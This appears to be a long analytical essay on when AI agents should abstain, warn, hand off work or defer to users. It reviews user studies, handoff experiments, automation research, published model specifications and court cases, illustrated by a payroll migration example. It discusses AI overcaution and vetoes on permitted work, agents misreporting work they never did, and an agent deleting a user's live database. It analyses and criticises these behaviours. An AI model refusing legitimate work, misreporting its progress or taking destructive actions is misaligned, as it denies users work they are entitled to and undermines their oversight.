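Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstentions spared the confident users the effort of weighing advice against their own judgment. These users reported less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6, but did not become measurably more confident in the AI's recommendations. In the researchers' own model, the lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

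The comparison also tested more than whether the AI gave advice. When one version abstained, the other recommended an alternative that was sometimes no better than the user's own choice, which could have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, but the study had so few confident users that they could have missed an effect.

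All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting it could never make a decision worse. With a model that makes mistakes, keeping users receptive could also lead them to accept more bad advice. The AI abstained at random, although participants had been told it would advise when its input was likely to help. The experiment therefore measured how people react to a selective adviser, but not the added benefit of withholding the worst advice.

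Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react to the refusals themselves. They showed 599 people 18 questions on topics such as health and law, each with an AI's response. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of the questions, sometimes with a short reason. Half of the answers it did give were false.

People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers ranked in between, even though people rated them less accurate than true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when the AI refused twice, but only to 1.4 when it refused four times, which was not a statistically significant increase.

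Participants rated the answers the AI did give as equally accurate whether it had refused none, two or four of the questions. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't read refusals as a sign of a careful system. But half of the answers were false in every group, so refusing had not made them more accurate, and participants were right not to trust them more. The experiment can't show whether people would notice if refusals did remove a model's worst answers.

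People were dissatisfied with individual refusals, but they rated the system as a whole about the same in all five groups. However, those with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Participants in both experiments worked through prepared questions, so the results are weak evidence of what people do when they need an answer. A real user might rephrase the question, try another model, ask a colleague or give up. If an agent declines to work on a payroll program, the engineer might tell it to try again, and then the abstention would have achieved very little.

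### Showing uncertainty instead of abstaining

A model can also give its answer and indicate how unsure it is. People then see right answers that abstaining would have withheld, but they also see wrong ones. In Bondi and colleagues' test, people who knew that the AI had deferred were right 61.9% of the time without its prediction and about 59% of the time with it. This is roughly a comparison between abstaining and giving an uncertain answer, and abstaining did slightly better, although the images were unusually hard for the model.

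Early work on language models suggested that the wording of uncertainty matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, four of which were correct. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

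None of the displays significantly changed how often people reached the right conclusion, which was 62% to 66% of the time in every group. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty). Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

By contrast, scores for each step, meant to encourage caution, made people less confident in their own conclusions but also less likely to check them. People shown the scores followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information.

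Poor uncertainty estimates may explain some of this. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, which is now out of date, and deliberately kept its estimates even when they were overconfident. They also used a different method to produce each display, so the effects may come from the quality of the scores as well as how they were shown. Better estimates could give better results, but an engineer can't assume that a confidence score on each converted program will lead anyone to check the right ones.

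The experiment did not include a version that abstained. On the evidence so far, withholding an answer looks better when the model's answer is about as likely to be wrong as right and the user can judge the case without it. Showing the answer makes more sense when it is usually right, or when the user can check it quickly. If an engineer can compare a converted program with Oracle's output in a minute, an uncertain attempt is more useful than no attempt.

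### What a useful handoff contains

A half-finished job is harder to hand over than a photograph, because the next person has to work out what has already happened. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this extra work by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points across 75 bug-fixing jobs and giving the unfinished work to another agent. Every successor received the same files, and some also received a full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary or a structured note.

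The table shows results for two of the three successor models. Steps are the median number of actions and tool results the successor needed.

| Information passed on with the files | Qwen: jobs solved | Qwen: steps | Devstral: jobs solved | Devstral: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

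Information about the earlier work consistently saved effort, but it had less effect on whether the job succeeded. For Qwen and the third model, Gemma, the increases in success rate with a summary or note were not statistically significant. At 61 of the interruption points, the bug was already fixed and the successor only had to avoid undoing the fix. On the 110 unfinished jobs, even the best handoffs led to success 24% to 28% of the time.

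Successors given no information by the first agent needed the most steps when that agent had run a test, seen it fail and started on a fix. The files showed the latest change, but not the reason for it or what had failed. Failed attempts are therefore worth recording, though a person writing up unfinished work might be tempted to leave them out.

The successors were AI agents, so the results may not apply directly to people. The full log worked best for Devstral, but the first message containing it was typically about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the structured note, and few engineers would read the longer one. The summary and the structured note did about equally well, so a fixed form may help mainly by making empty fields easy to see.

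KC and Budathoki's form lists the files that changed, the latest test, the evidence so far, what is still uncertain, what to check, and what the successor may need to undo. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design for an agent that monitors another agent, adds the user's original request and the reason for the handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), which studies how restrictions can weaken as agents pass work along, also records which actions remain forbidden and who can remove an obstacle.

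For a payroll program in the Oracle migration, a useful handoff might tell the engineer that:

- the new program's overtime totals differ from Oracle's for 12 of 400 test employees;
- the agent has tried two fixes, and the second made the errors worse;
- all the changes are on the test copy, and the live database is untouched;
- nobody may switch payroll to the new system until the finance manager approves the totals;
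- the agent stopped because it could not tell whether an empty overtime field means no hours or a missing record.

The engineer should check the agent's account, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done and models often give wrong reasons for abstaining. KC and Budathoki had software fill in some fields of the notes from the logs, such as the files changed and the last test run, and told the successor models to check the rest. Even so, one successor did slightly worse on unfinished jobs with notes than with only the files. The researchers warn that notes can leave out crucial evidence and that a successor can trust them too much.

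Logs can't supply everything either. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) studied people handing over their own work and found that reports combining their accounts with system data were more useful than reports based on either alone. Usefulness was estimated from the content of the reports, and nobody resumed the work. The system data was good for establishing the current state of the task, while people contributed plans, intentions and warnings. Similarly, an agent's log would show that the agent had stopped before changing the live database, but not that the finance department needs the system left alone until it runs payroll on Thursday.

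Commercial systems pass on some of this information. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends a human representative the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of these examples includes a check that the person receiving the work has understood it.

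An agent that needs only one fact from a person doesn't have to hand over the whole task. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, lets an agent ask a short question with a set of possible answers and a default if nobody replies in time. In its example, a customer with two open orders has asked to cancel one, and the agent asks which. The default needs care. If an agent writing a payroll program assumed by default that an empty overtime field meant no hours, it could underpay people because the engineer didn't reply in time. If the agent waits instead, the engineer can answer in a few seconds and leave the rest of the program to the agent.

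## Experiments and arguments on who should have the final say

If the migration agent doubts that it can convert a payroll program and the engineer wants it to carry on, one of them has to give way. In experiments that gave this kind of decision sometimes to a machine and sometimes to a person, neither did consistently better. The results and arguments favour splitting the decision, so that the model estimates its chance of success, the user sets the acceptable risk, and fixed limits cover irreversible actions.

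### Experiments that varied who switches control

In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to take over a task or give it back, while in adaptable automation the person decides. Much of the early research used simulated flying or process control, and NASA supported some of it.

Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students run a simulated water system. They kept two reservoirs at the right level while watching four gauges and clicking on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In one version the student decided when this happened, and in four others the computer decided based on the student's performance.

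Students controlled the reservoirs about equally well in all five versions. The best overall results came when the computer decided when to take over the gauges and the student decided when to take them back, but this depended on leaving the gauges to the computer much of the time. Students made more "mode errors", such as trying to reset a gauge the computer was already handling, when the computer made the switch. These errors were less common in a second experiment, in which the computer signalled the student to switch instead of switching by itself.

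Making the decision can itself be a burden. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave people several flight-like tasks, one of which a computer could take over. In one experiment, the computer switched according to the ratio of the person's fast to slower brain waves, which was used as a sign of engagement. In the other, people pressed a button to get ten seconds of automation. The researchers matched each person who had control with someone who got the same switches at the same times but couldn't influence them. Both had the same amount of automation, so any difference between them came from controlling the switches.

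People who pressed the button did worse than their matched partners on one of the other tasks and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most also did worst on the task it automated, though they may have pressed it because they were already struggling. The only significant difference between the button and the brain-based system was that the button led to a higher workload. The brain-based experiment had just 40 participants, half of them without control, so a real difference in performance could have gone undetected.

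In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out the lines on a screen and the tones in their earphones that lasted less time than the rest, with help from a computer that was right 90% of the time. In one experiment, 36 participants chose among four levels of help, from none to letting the computer answer while they vetoed its mistakes. In another, the researchers assigned the level. People did better with an assigned level, and Thropp and colleagues conclude that the control people want may differ from what they need. Choosing a level also took attention away from the lines and tones, which may explain part of the result.

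People in a driving simulator study also did not always prefer the system they performed better with. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, had 24 people drive a car with a slow and a quick steering setting. In one condition, the car changed the setting at fixed points on the route. In another, an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same points, and the driver changed the setting by pressing a button. On curves, people kept to their lane better and found driving easier when the car made the change, but many still ranked the automatic system low.

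The car had an advantage that a migration agent lacks, because the researchers had designed the road and knew in advance where each setting would suit it. Two earlier studies that Melman and colleagues describe suggest that machine control does worse when the trigger for switching is poor. In a 2012 study by Sauer and colleagues, performance was similar whether the person or the machine switched, but people reported a higher workload when the machine switched according to their performance than when it responded to set events or they switched themselves. The performance trigger may have been too insensitive to bring help when people needed it. In a 2013 study by Li and colleagues, people found the machine's rules for switching confusing or inappropriate.

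When Li's participants were in charge, they often chose the highest level of automation, which left them little to do. Giving users the final say therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stay involved.

A machine can also make a suggestion and leave the decision to the person. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) tested this with 40 people on a simulated air traffic control task. During the automated periods, they performed better when the computer had suggested automation than when it had imposed it. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) studied 27 people assembling gearboxes with a robot. The work went fastest when the robot adjusted its own speed. People who set the speed themselves felt more autonomous but found the task more demanding. The results gave no consistent reason to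 prefer either design.

In most of these experiments, the machine stepped in to help based on the person's workload or performance, without any check of whether the machine could do the job. A migration agent would have to recognize when it is likely to fail, which is much harder than measuring a student's slow reactions. The experiments therefore can't show whether the agent or the engineer would be better at judging the agent's limits.

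The burdens of deciding probably do carry over. If the agent asks for permission before each of 224 programs, answering will take up much of the time the engineer hoped to save. If it stops work on a program without making this obvious, the engineer may assume it is still working. Montgomery's signals and Clamann's suggestions both point towards an agent that recommends a handoff and lets the engineer confirm it, at least when there are few enough recommendations for the engineer to read.

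### Arguments for the user

The best argument for letting users set the threshold is that they usually know how bad a failure would be. In the earlier example, only the first engineer should have let the agent run, because he or she could undo mistakes and the second engineer couldn't. The agent had no way to tell which engineer it was working for.

But users can misjudge the stakes too. Grigorev didn't realise he was approving the deletion of his live database, although the evidence was in a file the agent had unpacked. When an agent asks for approval, it should therefore tell the user any facts it has found that affect the stakes, such as which database a command will delete.

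Users may also be able to check the work, so they can reasonably attempt tasks with a lower chance of success. An engineer who can compare a converted program's output with Oracle's has a better basis for deciding than the agent's opinion of its own ability. This argument is weaker when the check is unreliable, and many failures are hard to see. Occasional checks would probably miss much of the damage that models did to documents in Laban and colleagues' test.

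A more basic argument is that people are entitled to take risks with their own work. An engineer might want to see what the agent does with a very difficult program on a test copy, even if the agent has only a 20% chance of success. If the agent declined, it would replace the engineer's attitude to risk with one its developer chose. That is paternalistic, and it would prevent the engineer from running a low-risk experiment.

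The objection to paternalism is much weaker when someone else would bear the loss. If employees could lose their overtime pay, the engineer's willingness to take the risk isn't enough, because the employees never agreed to it. Someone who answers to them, such as the finance manager, should have a say.

Finally, the user or the user's employer is usually held responsible for the result, which gives them a reason to be careful. But responsibility for a failure doesn't help anyone detect it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. An engineer who must approve 224 programs in an afternoon could easily end up in that position. Holding the engineer responsible is fair only if they have the time and information to decide well.

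### Arguments for the model

The agent works on every program, while the engineer may look at only a few. Suppose five of the 224 converted programs are faulty and the engineer checks 20 at random. The engineer has about a 62% chance of missing all five. An agent that could recognise its own faulty programs would be a far better safeguard than such a spot check.

The agent works on every program, but it may not be able to tell which ones are wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, models' estimates ranked successes above failures only slightly better than chance. If the migration agent is no better, a veto would mostly let it block work at random. Newer models may be better judges, and the argument for giving the model more authority gets stronger as its estimates improve.

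The other main argument is that novices can't judge work they couldn't do. A shop owner who asks a model to draft a contract may not know which clauses matter, so telling them to "check important info" accomplishes very little. People who lack expertise also often have the most reason to ask a model for help.

This argument is weaker where checking is easier than doing. A payroll clerk who can't write code can still compare last month's payslips from the old and new systems. The clerk would miss an error in a rule that applies only at the end of the year, but would catch many others. So whether a novice can decide depends partly on whether the model or the developer gives them something to compare the result with.

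Letting the model decide also gives its developer some authority, and the developer's interests can differ from the user's. A company that charges by usage earns more when its agent attempts hopeless jobs. A company worried about lawsuits or bad publicity may prefer that its model refuse too often, and one that sells several models could profit if its cheapest model declined work it could have done. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but users cannot easily confirm this from individual refusals.

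### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company released the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

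In an ordinary disagreement, the user decides. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's position as warning people about a foolish choice and then letting them make it. The spec allows a model to point out consequences the user has overlooked, but OpenAI says that a model that secretly decides what the user "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

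According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask before taking an unclear, sensitive or expensive action. In one of the spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent is able to pay the bill, but it asks because the user may know whether the change is genuine.

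The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave detailed guidance on questions at the edge of a model's ability, and Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

- a confident right answer;
- a right answer with a caveat;
- no answer;
- a wrong answer with a caveat;
- a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's order of outcomes isn't enough to determine when a model should answer, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose a right answer with a caveat is worth 0.8 and no answer is worth 0. If a wrong answer with a caveat is worth -0.2, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 20% (0.2/1.0). If a wrong answer is worth -2, the chance must be above 71% (2/2.8). Both sets of values fit OpenAI's order, so the decision still has to depend on the user's stakes.

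Under the 2025 version, models also had to make an effort before giving up. In its example of a hard maths problem, a model that tried several approaches and then admitted failure had only "minor issues", but one that immediately called the question too hard had broken the rules. That is sensible for maths, where a failed attempt does little harm. For work on a live database, the rules on side effects mattered more. Under those rules, models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and consider backups and trial runs before taking any that aren't.

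Models were to express uncertainty in ordinary language and give percentages only if the user or the company running the application asked for them. "I think this will work" is natural in conversation, but an engineer who wants to apply a 90% threshold would have to ask for a number.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, takes a broadly similar approach. It says Claude should act like a conscientious professional who knows the limits of their expertise, is honest about their confidence and mistakes, and points out when a plan seems wrong while respecting the decision of the person in charge. It adds that the best time for an agent to pause for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action. Anthropic's summary of the document also lists not undermining appropriate human oversight among Claude's priorities.

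Both companies therefore want the model to give an honest warning and the user to make most of the decisions. These are only intentions, and KIberblick points out that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the spec. An overconfident model may also give no warning because it predicts that it will succeed.

### Whom the law has held responsible

Courts have mostly dealt with the related question of who is responsible when someone relies on a model's mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Both lawyers stood by the citations after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that lawyers must make sure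 their filings are accurate. Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for similar filings.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a customer, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's policy page, which said the opposite. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

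In both cases, whoever presented the model's answer to someone else had to pay. The lawyers were users and Air Canada was the chatbot's provider, so neither users nor providers are always held responsible. The outcomes seem to depend on who could reasonably have been expected to check the answer. The lawyers had a professional duty to look up the decisions, while Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline's statement about its own fares.

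*Moffatt* also suggests that a company can't rely on a correct document elsewhere to excuse a wrong answer. If the migration agent assured the engineer that a program handled empty text correctly, a contrary note on page 80 of the manual might not protect the agent's developer. That is only a guess, because the tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and a contract between two businesses could divide the loss differently.

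These rulings give a company a practical reason to keep the power to stop an agent, since the company may have to pay for what the agent does, but they don't show who would make the better decision. The EU AI Act also supports keeping that power, because it requires that people be able to overrule high-risk systems.

### Dividing the decision

OpenAI already divides authority over its models among several parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build applications direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within whatever limits remain.

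Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the user and the model agree on a "scope of autonomy" for a long job, which covers which goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The scope can include a spending limit and a list of permitted tools, and always has a time after which the model stops. OpenAI warned against making the scope so narrow that people have to confirm trivial steps, because they may get used to approving everything.

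Such an agreement could include a minimum chance of success. In the Oracle migration, the agent would estimate its chance of success, the engineer would set a minimum for each kind of action, and the developer or the company would add fixed limits for actions that are hard to undo. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Agent's estimate | Engineer's minimum | Fixed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
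| Release a converted internal report | 60% | 33% | None | The agent goes ahead |
| Release a converted payroll program | 60% | 90% | None | The program goes to the engineer |
| Switch payroll to the new system | 95% | 90% | The finance manager must approve | The agent waits |
| Delete the old Oracle database | 99% | 90% | Only a person may do it | The agent stops |

The weak point is the agent's estimate. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its chances by 35 points. If the migration agent did the same, its real chance of success with the internal report would be 25%, which is below the engineer's minimum, and it would go ahead when it shouldn't. Its real chance of switching payroll successfully would be 60%, but the finance manager would still have to approve the switch.

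The fixed limits work in that case because they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own ability. They also delay or block actions that would have gone well, which is easy to justify when the action is rare and a mistake would be permanent. Applying the same limit to all 224 conversions would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

A written instruction may not be enough to enforce a fixed limit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the "root" level, where users can't override it, to the "user" level, where they can do so explicitly. This may change little in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects, but it makes clear that they can waive the precaution. A company that never wants its agent to delete an old database should therefore withhold permission to delete it.

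The "user" may also be several people. The engineer can judge the code, the finance manager knows what a payroll error would cost, and an administrator controls the permissions. If one person holds all three roles, as Grigorev did on his own site, the arrangement offers much less protection.

### When the model warns and the user insists

Suppose the agent warns the engineer that a job will probably fail, and the engineer tells it to continue. The user has the final say if the design lets the agent continue, while the model has a veto if the design makes it stop.

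Which is better depends on how accurate the warnings are and how bad a failure is. For example, an agent might be given 100 jobs, of which 70 would succeed and 30 would fail. It warns about 18 of the 30 failures but also about 14 of the successes, so 32 jobs carry a warning and 68 don't. As before, each success is worth 1 and each failure is worth −L.

| Cost of a failure (L) | Value of running the 32 jobs with a warning | Value of running the 68 jobs without one |
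|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | −22 | 32 |
| 9 | −148 | −52 |

The user with L = 0.5 should ignore the warnings, and a veto would leave this user 5 worse off. The user with L = 9 shouldn't run any of the jobs, whether or not the agent warns about them. Warnings from this agent should change a user's decision only when L is between about 0.8 (14/18) and 4.7 (56/12), as it is for the user with L = 2.

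If users know their stakes and act on them, a warning is better than a veto because it leaves low-stakes users free to continue. But users don't always act on warnings. Suppose half the users have L = 0.5 and always continue, while the other half have L = 2 and continue after a random share of warnings. Once that share passes 23% (5/22), a veto would be better for the two groups taken together. The case for letting users override the model therefore depends partly on how often they do so without a good reason, which nobody seems to have measured for agents doing long jobs.

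Some users will have a good reason to insist. The engineer may know that a colleague made a backup an hour ago, or that the old system will stay online for another month. These facts lower L without changing the agent's chance of success. Other information, such as what an empty overtime field means, can raise the chance of success. Repeating the order does neither, so if the agent estimates a 40% chance of success before the engineer insists, it should still estimate 40% afterwards unless it has learned something new. The 2025 *Model Spec* had a related rule that a model shouldn't change its position on a factual question merely to agree with the user.

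The agent could therefore ask about a specific fact instead of asking only for approval. "Is there a backup from today that someone has restored successfully?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Continue?" This design seems sensible, but the experiments on adaptive and adaptable automation didn't test it, and users could learn to answer "yes" to any question they must answer to continue.

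The agent can also make continuing less risky by converting the payroll program on a test copy, keeping the original and recording every change. The engineer still gets an attempt, and a failure does far less damage. The agent only needs to give the engineer one clear warning, but if the engineer wants to release the converted program, the agent should report that it still doubts the result, so that the next person to work on payroll knows about the problem.

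The engineer's insistence should carry less weight when other people would be harmed. If the overtime totals are wrong for 12 test employees, the engineer can reasonably order another attempt at the conversion, but shouldn't put the program into use alone. The agent can prepare everything and wait for the finance manager's approval.

Insisting can't help when the request has no correct answer. After the judge in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. Similarly, if the engineer insists that the agent migrate an archive table that never existed, the agent can search again in case it missed it. But if it finds nothing, it should report that, because it could complete the task only by making up the data.
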